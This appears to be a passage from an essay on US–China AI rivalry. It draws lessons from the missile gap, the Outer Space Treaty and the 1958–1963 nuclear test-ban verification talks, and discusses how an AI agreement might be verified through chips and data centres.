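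The earlier forecasts were so wrong mainly because analysts knew the missile worked but had to guess how many the Soviets would want. In an annex that June, the CIA (1961) admitted that the trends were "only dimly seen". It explained that American experience was a poor guide because large missiles were new to both countries and the two might plan to use them differently. The R-7 was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. The Air Force still argued that, given the missile's early success, the Soviets must have deployed "substantial" numbers.

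Satellite photographs did much to settle the question. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes. That August, the secret CORONA satellite programme returned its first film, in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air. The early satellites were unreliable, and clouds often blocked their view, as Gresham notes in a magazine history. But the satellites could photograph far more territory than an aircraft could.

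Analysts used the Soviet test ranges to learn what a missile site looked like, then searched for similar shapes elsewhere. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, while many suspected places were empty. The empty places mattered most for the estimate because analysts had to search much of the country to show that there were few missiles, whereas one photograph could prove that a missile existed. Censors removed the sources from the published estimate, but its remark that coverage had improved since mid-1960 is consistent with the use of CORONA satellite photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, also reported that the force was small.

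The new evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. American debate had focused on the one class of missile in which the Soviets were weak.

### Who gained from the error

The Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Self-interest probably explains part of this difference. But even the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 was roughly ten times the number at Plesetsk, so honest uncertainty must explain much of the error.

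Democrats, including Symington and John F. Kennedy, used the gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election, and missile manufacturers stood to gain from it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also won attention for a time by boasting of missiles he didn't have, but this helped his American opponents argue for more weapons.

Kennedy's government learned within its first year that the United States was ahead in missiles, but it kept building them. It eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, kept in underground silos and ready to launch within minutes. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. His statement ended Khrushchev's bluff, and Khrushchev's real position was worse than before. The next year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians disagree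 about how far he wanted to correct the balance and how far to protect Cuba. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He thought each side's buildup had driven the other's, much as Herz's security dilemma predicts. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that American restraint would have kept the Soviet force small. In the September 1961 estimate, written after the correction, US intelligence analysts still judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

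### DeepSeek and other "Sputnik moments"

China had an AI "Sputnik moment" before the United States did. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used the phrase to describe the victories of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and the plan alarmed Washington.

The best-known American case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors worried partly because DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model on which R1 was built, a figure that left out earlier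 experiments and salaries.

R1 showed that a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips could come close to recent American work. It did not show that China had overtaken the United States, since OpenAI had previewed a similar model, o1, four months earlier. It also did not show that China had enough chips to run such models for everyone who wanted them. Unlike Sputnik, R1 was not the first of its kind. It was also much easier to assess than Sputnik, because anyone could download it and test it within days.

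Politicians still used DeepSeek's R1 to support what they already wanted. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke an order by President Biden that had "hamstrung" American companies. The order had mostly required developers of the largest models to report on their work and safety tests, which seems unlikely to explain DeepSeek's progress.

### How the race story spread

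*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the idea of an AI race with China. Liu tells much of the same story in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She writes that the idea took hold after China's 2017 AI plan and that technology companies soon found it useful. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

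The defence companies Palantir and Scale AI similarly argued for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large government contracts. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". Opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times.

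Members of both parties in Congress adopted the language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked national rivalry and that senators then repeated the link between unrestricted development and American values. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said at a hearing in May 2025 that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission had already proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

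Anthropic and Nvidia agree there is a race but draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, though Anthropic's also follows from its stated fears about powerful AI. Likewise, each armed service's forecast in 1960 favoured its own weapons.

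Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". He argues mainly from China's actions. China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. If he is right, Americans are repeating the mistake that the CIA's 1961 annex warned about by assuming that a rival wants the technology for the same purposes they do.

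A claim that serves the people who make it can still be true. Evidence that OpenAI profits from talk of a race is not evidence of what the Chinese government intends. In 2018 Xi ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* accepts that people use the rivalry to advance their own aims, but doubts that this drives most American policy.

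Ó hÉigeartaigh has a good case against the claim that China is already sprinting towards AGI, but a weaker one against the claim that China and the United States compete seriously. The missile gap also shows how a false claim can become more accurate later, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the same could happen with talk of an AI race. There is a little evidence that American language affects Chinese debate. When Trump's AI plan declared a race for "global dominance" in 2025, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting complained that it made arguing for safety rules much harder. But this is one person's remark, which the American researcher Samm Sacks passed on to Liu.

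### How far China is behind

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk estimates a similar gap of six to seven months.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The index also counted 50 notable American models to China's 30, but put China ahead in research publications and robots.

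The two results are compatible, because one measures time and the other measures scores. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, one percent below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3. The release came three months after OpenAI released o3 and seven months after OpenAI announced it. The margins of error overlap, so the scores aren't enough to conclude with confidence that o3 was better.

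A small percentage can also hide a real difference. Stanford's 2025 edition took its comparison from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, which produces ratings like those in chess. If the top model has a rating of 1,500 and its rival's is 2.7 percent lower, people will prefer the top model only about 56 percent of the time. This difference hardly matters for ordinary questions, but on a long and difficult task the better model might succeed where the other fails, and votes on short answers would not reveal it.

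The measured gap also depends on the date, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the gap jumps with each release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the American models. scaling01 prefers the line, which is less sensitive to a single release but can miss a sudden change.

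Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This differs from the gap between the United States and China because it includes American companies' open models and leaves out Chinese companies' closed ones. People may confuse the two gaps because many strong open-weight models are Chinese.

The gap looks much larger in computing power. Epoch's rough estimates imply that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 100 times as much computation to train as the Qwen3 model released the same month, but scored only two points higher. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. He thinks Chinese companies compete more on efficiency,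 getting people to use AI, and building it into machines.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and they are almost no guide to military strength. An army also needs suitable data, secure communications, trained soldiers and, for drones, factories. A country that is seven months behind on tests could be ahead in putting AI into weapons, or much further behind. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that states can get AI good enough for strategic purposes without building frontier models, because open models catch up within months.

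The analysts of 1961 could correct their figures because an ICBM needed a large launch site with a recognisable shape. Satellite photographs can show a drone factory, but not the software in a drone or how well it works. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Two countries might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

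## How satellites came under agreed rules, 1955 to 1967

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, no treaty settled whether a satellite could pass over another state without permission. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state controls the airspace above its territory, so foreign aircraft need its consent to enter. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention but claimed the same right under its own law. The convention doesn't define how high airspace extends. If airspace had no upper limit, any government could forbid satellites to pass over its territory.

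Operators cannot steer a satellite around a country that refuses overflight. A low satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. The Earth turns more than 22 degrees in that time, so each circuit lies further west than the last. Unless it stays above the equator, the satellite soon passes over most of the countries in a wide band of latitudes. Requiring prior consent for overflight would have given dozens of governments a veto over almost every launch.

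### The American plan for freedom of space

The Eisenhower administration began considering rules for satellites more than two years before Sputnik, because it wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. In February 1955 a panel on surprise attack, chaired by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended launching a small scientific satellite first. According to *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992), the panel wanted this satellite to establish "freedom of space" in international law for the military satellites that would follow. Eisenhower's advisers had in mind something like the law of the high seas, which allows ships of every country to cross them.

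Donald Quarles, then an assistant secretary of defence, drafted the National Security Council's satellite policy, *NSC 5520* (20 May 1955). *NSC 5520* found no obstacle in international law to a small scientific satellite, which it called a test of freedom of space. It recommended a launch under international auspices, provided that no action implied the satellite needed consent from the countries it passed over. Eisenhower approved the policy on 27 May.

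Satellites were planned as part of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research scheduled for July 1957 to December 1958. Eisenhower later pointed out in *Statement by the President* (1957) that its organisers had called for satellites at a meeting in Rome in October 1954, with Soviet scientists present. The U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955) record that the American scientists involved wanted other countries to be free to inspect the satellite before launch and track it in flight.

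Hall calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for reconnaissance. Historians still disagree about how much this motive mattered in 1955, and the directive also gave scientific and psychological reasons. In a letter attached to it, Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, called the contest for prestige "a race that we cannot afford to lose". He also advised getting many countries to support the project publicly, so that Soviet propaganda could not easily make it look sinister. Rockefeller saw the first launch in zero-sum terms, but he supported a plan whose main legal principle would protect Soviet satellites as much as American ones.

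### Open Skies

Eisenhower also sought Soviet permission for aerial reconnaissance. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed this proposal, known as Open Skies, as spying.

The terms of the exchange were equal, but the Soviets would have given up more. Anyone could learn much about American bases from maps and newspapers, while Soviet secrecy hid targets from American bombers and hid the weakness of Soviet forces from everyone. Hall reports that Eisenhower later admitted he had expected a refusal. The U-2 was also nearly ready, so Eisenhower could start photographing the Soviet Union without an agreement.

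Eight days after the Geneva proposal, the White House announced the scientific satellite. Officials avoided linking it to military missiles. In 1956 the administration barred them from discussing space flight in public because it feared starting an international argument over freedom of space.

### How Sputnik set the precedent

The American satellite might have been a weaker test of overflight than its planners wanted. The technical annex to NSC 5520 considered an orbit between 35 degrees north and 35 degrees south. A satellite in that orbit would have passed over many countries but not the Soviet Union, whose southernmost point lay just north of 35 degrees north. The first American satellites, launched in early 1958, did stay south of the Soviet border. Sputnik's orbit reached about 65 degrees north and south, so it passed over both superpowers.

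On 8 October 1957 Quarles, by now deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to NASA. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles told his colleagues that Sputnik had flown over practically every nation and that nobody had protested, the National Security Council (1957) recorded. A Soviet lawyer, G. P. Zadorozhny, argued that Sputnik had not flown over other countries, because the Earth's rotation had carried them beneath it.

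Quarles was less keen on active cooperation. The Soviets had offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites, and he told the same meeting that the government was inclined to find a good reason to refuse. He said American instruments were better, so the United States would lose more than it gained. This relative-gains argument did not apply to freedom of overflight, because neither government had to give the other anything.

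### From practice to law

The first proposals for a formal agreement failed. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles that passed through it. The Soviets were ahead in these missiles. In March they offered to ban military uses of space if the United States also gave up its foreign bases. Each government had asked the other to surrender its main advantage, as Baruch and Gromyko had done in 1946.

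The United Nations General Assembly set up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958. Only three of its 18 members, the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia, belonged to the Soviet bloc. Those three boycotted it, and India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) also stayed away. The remaining 13 concluded in 1959 that the satellites of the Geophysical Year might have started a general rule that states could launch over one another's territory. According to Hall, an American directive of December 1959 welcomed this conclusion but noted that the committee had accepted only flights for "peaceful uses".

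The assembly replaced the temporary committee with a permanent one of 24 members, including seven from the Soviet bloc. Quarrels over its officers and voting rules kept it from meeting until November 1961. In 1962 it agreed to work by consensus, which gave each superpower a veto of the kind Baruch had tried to take away in 1946.

On 20 December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously passed resolution 1721. It declared that international law applies in outer space, that all states may explore and use space, and that none may claim part of it as territory. It also asked governments to report their launches to the UN. The resolution was not legally binding, but after voting for it, neither superpower could easily claim that satellites needed permission to pass overhead.

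The two still disagreed about what counted as peaceful. The United States took the word to mean "non-aggressive", which allowed spying, while the Soviets wanted to exclude spying. In October 1958 the director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency had told the Air Force to stop calling its reconnaissance satellite a "Weapon System", partly to make diplomatic protests less effective, according to Hall. The State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* records a proposal to give top priority to this satellite, renamed Sentry, and to Discoverer. It describes Discoverer, the public cover for the CORONA spy satellites, as a programme for "guidance and recovery".

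In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that gathering intelligence from satellites was incompatible with mankind's aims in space. It had successfully flown its own photographic satellite only weeks earlier. In July 1963 Khrushchev joked to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that he might show him Soviet satellite photographs. By the end of that year, as the Soviet programme grew, Soviet diplomats had dropped the objection. The timing suggests that the Soviets changed their position once they had satellites to protect, though relations also improved after the Cuban missile crisis.

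On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, which called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. That December it adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, which left out the clause against reconnaissance that the Soviet Union had proposed. The Outer Space Treaty made most of these provisions legally binding. Governments signed it on 27 January 1967, and it took effect that October.

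### What Article IV bans

Article IV contains two sets of rules. The first bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into Earth orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but governments generally understand the term to include chemical and biological weapons.

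The second set of rules applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states may use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, though soldiers may take part in research. The treaty has no such general rule for orbit.

| Activity | Does Article IV ban it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit | Yes |
| Building a military base on the Moon | Yes |
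| Photographing another country from orbit | No |
| Firing a nuclear missile that passes through space | No, because the warhead does not enter orbit |
| Keeping a conventional weapon in orbit | No |
| Shooting down a satellite with a conventional missile | No |

The Soviet Union came close to breaking the treaty. In November 1967, less than a month after it took effect, McNamara announced that the Soviets were probably testing a "fractional orbital" missile. Its warhead would enter a low orbit and come down before completing it, so it could approach the United States from the south, where American radars were weakest. He said this did not violate the treaty because the weapon would not complete an orbit. This was a generous reading, since the treaty doesn't mention complete orbits, but it was easier to defend while the tests carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviets put 18 of these missiles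 into service and dismantled them by 1983.

The treaty also did not ban conventional weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union did not break Article IV when it fired a cannon from an uncrewed space station, Salyut 3, in 1975.

### Why the two sides could agree

Neither superpower could attack the other's satellites without risking its own. Early interceptors were so inaccurate that they needed nuclear warheads, and a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites on both sides. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test above the Pacific in July 1962, disabled several satellites, including Britain's first. Even a precise attack would have invited retaliation against the attacker's satellites.

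Both governments also came to want satellite photographs. The United States gained more at first because the Soviet Union was harder to study by other means. But satellites let the Soviets watch American forces and, later, Chinese ones.

The orbital bombs they banned were poor weapons. NSC 5520 had explained in 1955 that a bomb released from a satellite would not fall on the country below but would "simply continue alongside in the orbit". The bomb needs a rocket to bring it down, and its owner has to wait until the orbit passes near the target. A missile on the ground can be launched at any time, and crews can repair it.

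This made the situation much easier than a prisoner's dilemma. If a weapon adds little to a state's strength, the state has little reason to cheat and little to fear if its rival does. The low risk mattered because nobody could tell from the ground whether a satellite carried a warhead, and the treaty did not provide for inspection in orbit. It gave states the right to visit each other's installations only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

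### Space as a model for AI

AI is most often compared with the atomic bomb, but Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) compares it with the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. Harding used to lead global policy at Google DeepMind and now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman sets out her argument in a review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). She credits Eisenhower, Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson with balancing national defence against the ideals of international cooperation, which led to the treaty of 1967. She argues that AI, like space in the 1950s, is "a blank sheet for global norms", and that strong political leaders could set rules for it that benefit everyone.

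Space has an advantage over the Baruch Plan as a model, because the rivals reached an agreement. They did so during a race and without first settling their other quarrels, which supports Palme's view that negotiation should not wait for good behaviour. But the documents suggest that ideals mattered less than Harding believes. Eisenhower's government promoted peaceful satellites largely because it wanted to spy, and the Soviets stopped objecting after they started spying too. This may be encouraging for AI, since it means rival governments can agree on rules without especially high-minded leaders.

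Chesterman thinks Harding exaggerates when she calls AI a blank sheet. He also finds space a curious example for a book about wider public participation, because a private individual, Elon Musk, now dominates the American space programme. He suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control. His point about Musk is fair, but it concerns who uses space today and does little to show whether rivals can agree on limits. A greater difficulty with the comparison is that governments ran both space programmes in the 1960s and could keep their promises themselves, whereas private companies build frontier AI.

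The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy institute, published another comparison, Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, after Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Scott agrees that the space race eventually produced a treaty but doubts that the analogy with AI goes much further. The space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, so one side could claim victory and both could move on. AI has no agreed finish line, because researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence is. It also affects the whole economy, while the space race mainly affected aerospace and telecommunications.

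Scott uses these differences to argue that nobody can win an AI race. They also make a treaty harder to write. In 1963 diplomats could ban nuclear weapons in orbit in one sentence because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon and an orbit were. A ban on a dangerous kind of AI would have to specify what it prohibits just as clearly. A promise not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch probably comes close to that, but a promise not to build superintelligence does not, because both sides would have to agree on what superintelligence is before anyone had built it.

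### Whether the treaty gave up anything

A sceptic can say that the superpowers gave up only what neither wanted. They kept their missiles and spy satellites, and the Soviets built an orbital weapon that exploited the limits of the treaty's wording. If so, the treaty recorded a decision both governments would have made anyway, and it offers little hope for AI, where the most dangerous systems may also be the most valuable.

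Some Air Force officers did want satellites to carry nuclear weapons. On 16 October 1957, twelve days after Sputnik's launch, officers briefed Quarles on military satellites and included this idea. He told them to drop it from their planning. Hall reports that Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt objected that they had no assurance the Soviets would show the same restraint, but Quarles did not give way. Eisenhower's officials later allowed only studies of offensive space weapons, because building them could have endangered free passage for satellites.

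Because of this early decision, no American air base or factory came to depend on orbital bombs. By contrast, both superpowers deployed missiles with multiple warheads in the 1970s, then spent decades trying to limit them over the objections of military services that had built their plans around these weapons. Bundy similarly argued that the best time to ban the hydrogen bomb was before the first test.

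Low military value did make the agreement possible, as the sceptic says, but the agreement still achieved something. In 1957 nobody could be sure that orbital weapons would stay unattractive, and if a government waits until it is certain, the weapon may gain defenders in the meantime. For AI, this is an argument for early bans on uses that nobody has yet deployed and whose value is doubtful. It is a much weaker argument for a ban on training more capable models, because companies already earn large sums from them and both governments want what they can do.

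An early ban that was easy to agree because governments had little interest in the weapon can also last after that interest grows. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. That April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the duty not to place such weapons in space. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The treaty gave other governments an agreed rule to cite, but it still provided no way to check what a satellite was carrying.

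## The talks on detecting nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963, and how an AI agreement could be checked

The Outer Space Treaty gave governments no way to check what a satellite carried, but the superpowers accepted this because a bomb in orbit was a poor weapon. Nuclear tests mattered much more to them, because new warheads depended on tests and a country that cheated on a ban might have gained a real advantage. From 1958 to 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators argued mostly about how to detect secret tests.

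Fallout had made a test ban popular. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower called this a gimmick but proposed a meeting of technical experts. Richards and Zavales (1996) write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviets thought the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

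### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air or the sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect because a deep explosion can leave all its debris in the rock. Distant instruments then pick up only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

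The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations first moves down. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations for this test. The waves from a small explosion soon fade into the background noise, so identifying one takes many more stations.

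The Americans calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify explosions of one kiloton, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise based on explosions of five kilotons. The published report recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The system would identify at least 90 percent of seismic disturbances as large as a five-kiloton explosion. It would also detect underground explosions of one kiloton, but could distinguish few of them from earthquakes.

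In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officers, Herbert Scoville reported that during the talks the Soviets waited several weeks for instructions before agreeing that aircraft could collect debris over a country's territory with foreign observers on board. They also gave up their own 130-post design. He concluded that they wanted an agreement enough to give way to sound technical arguments.

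The experts did not settle who would order inspections of the remaining suspicious events, which might number 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted every such event inspected, but the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts also had data from only one contained underground test, the American Rainier explosion of 1957, and they did not discuss how a country might hide a test.

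### How the agreement came apart

Negotiations for a treaty began on 31 October 1958, and the three countries soon stopped testing. Earlier in October, the United States had set off more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. Their seismic signals were weaker than scientists had expected from the Rainier test. A five-kiloton explosion therefore looked like a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

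Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be impossible to distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, called the new data considerably more reliable than the data from the Rainier test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But Richards and Zavales put the true number of indistinguishable earthquakes at approximately zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated how well a global network would detect them.

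The physicist Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then described a way to cheat. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock flexes and springs back instead of cracking, and much less of the energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend money finding ways around it.

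Cavities turned out to be hard to build. In 1962 American scientists planned one for a test of only 100 tons, and they expected building it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Although they were not trying to keep the work secret, by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started construction.

The Berkner panel also suggested using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would make signals stand out from the noise 1.5 to 2.5 times as clearly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. But opponents of a ban took the new findings as proof that nobody could verify one, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*.

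In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. American experts converted magnitude (*m*) into explosive yield in kilotons (*Y*) with a formula based on Nevada:

*m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y*

By this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for Nevada but only 2.5 for the main Soviet test site, where the rock carried the waves better. The same limit would therefore have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union, though neither side knew this at the time. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, but they also wanted a temporary halt to smaller tests and offered no quota of inspections.

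Meanwhile, the halt in testing continued without any means of verification. In late August 1961, the Soviet Union ended the halt and began its largest series of tests so far, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because buying it might have suggested that they planned to resume testing.

### The quarrel over inspections

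In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. In 1961 the Soviets offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy lowered the request to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. The Americans eventually asked for seven. The Soviets also offered to host three sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes.

How much better seven inspections were than three depended on the number of suspicious events. American scientists estimated in 1962 that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75, and 50 to 75 of all sizes, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the talks. Suppose one of 12 unidentified events was a secret test, and inspectors picked events at random and always recognized a test when they visited the site. They would catch it 58 percent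 of the time with seven inspections and 25 percent with three. With 60 events, their chances would fall to 12 percent with seven inspections and 5 percent with three.

Inspectors would have done better than this at choosing events, because they could have picked the most suspicious ones. But they might have done worse at the sites, where Scoville expected them to look for new tunnels and signs of supplies, and perhaps to drill many hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The negotiators were therefore arguing over a difference of about four inspections when the number of events they would have to explain was uncertain by much more than that.

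The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and many American senators feared that a few inspections would not stop secret tests. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, told a Senate subcommittee that a country could study most of the important scientific principles with explosions below three kilotons, some of which the proposed system might miss. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow, so a compromise of five would probably not have saved the ban.

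### What the 1963 treaty banned

The West had offered a simpler treaty in August 1962, and the Soviets had rejected it because it allowed underground tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped that objection, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also banned any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set it off. The drafters wanted this rule partly to stop a country from covering a bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground.

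The treaty created no body of inspectors. As Corden explains, each side relied on its national technical means, which include its own seismographs, aircraft, ships and satellites. But these could not detect everything the treaty banned. Nitze had admitted the year before that the United States could not tell whether the Soviets were testing in deep space. The United States also could not have proved that the Soviets had tested in a lake unless its inspectors visited the site. American officials included lakes in the ban anyway, because they did not want to test in Lake Michigan and hoped the Soviets would feel bound by the rule.

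The ban greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop countries from developing nuclear weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions that included extensive underground testing. Over the next 30 years, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. France and China never ratified the treaty.

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. Better detection in 1963 would have removed an honest objection to a ban, but it would not have persuaded people who wanted to keep testing.

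### What outsiders could see of AI

The 1952 panel thought debris from a hydrogen bomb test would mean neither country needed inspectors. Training an AI model leaves no debris, but it needs specialized chips, electricity and cooling. A small number of companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could track many of them from the factory. Satellites can photograph data centres under construction and measure the heat they give off, and electricity companies know how much power the centres use. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. An outside observer can tell that a data centre is being heavily used, but not whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions.

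Outsiders would find it much harder to observe an idea for a better algorithm, which may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops. They could also miss copied models and work spread over many small sites.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification worked because it relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. In their example, the 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI experts have no comparable test for whether a model will cause harm. The lack of such a test is a strong objection to an agreement that would permit only safe models, but a weaker one to a limit on chips or training runs, which inspectors could check without judging the model itself.

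But a limit on computation has the same problem as the magnitude threshold of 1960. Negotiators would be using the number of operations as a proxy for the model's ability. In the test talks, the relation between seismic magnitude and explosive yield varied with the rock at each site, but it did not change over time. The relation between computation and ability keeps changing as methods improve, and a developer with secret methods would know that the official limit was out of date.

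Governments could copy the approach of 1963 and limit only what is visible from outside, such as new data centres above a certain size. That would avoid much of the dispute over inspectors and slow the largest training runs, but companies could keep improving their algorithms and using their best models in private. The comparison is also limited because fallout was itself one of the harms that people wanted to stop, while a large data centre is only a sign that somebody may be building something dangerous. Moving the work out of sight might therefore leave the danger as great as before.

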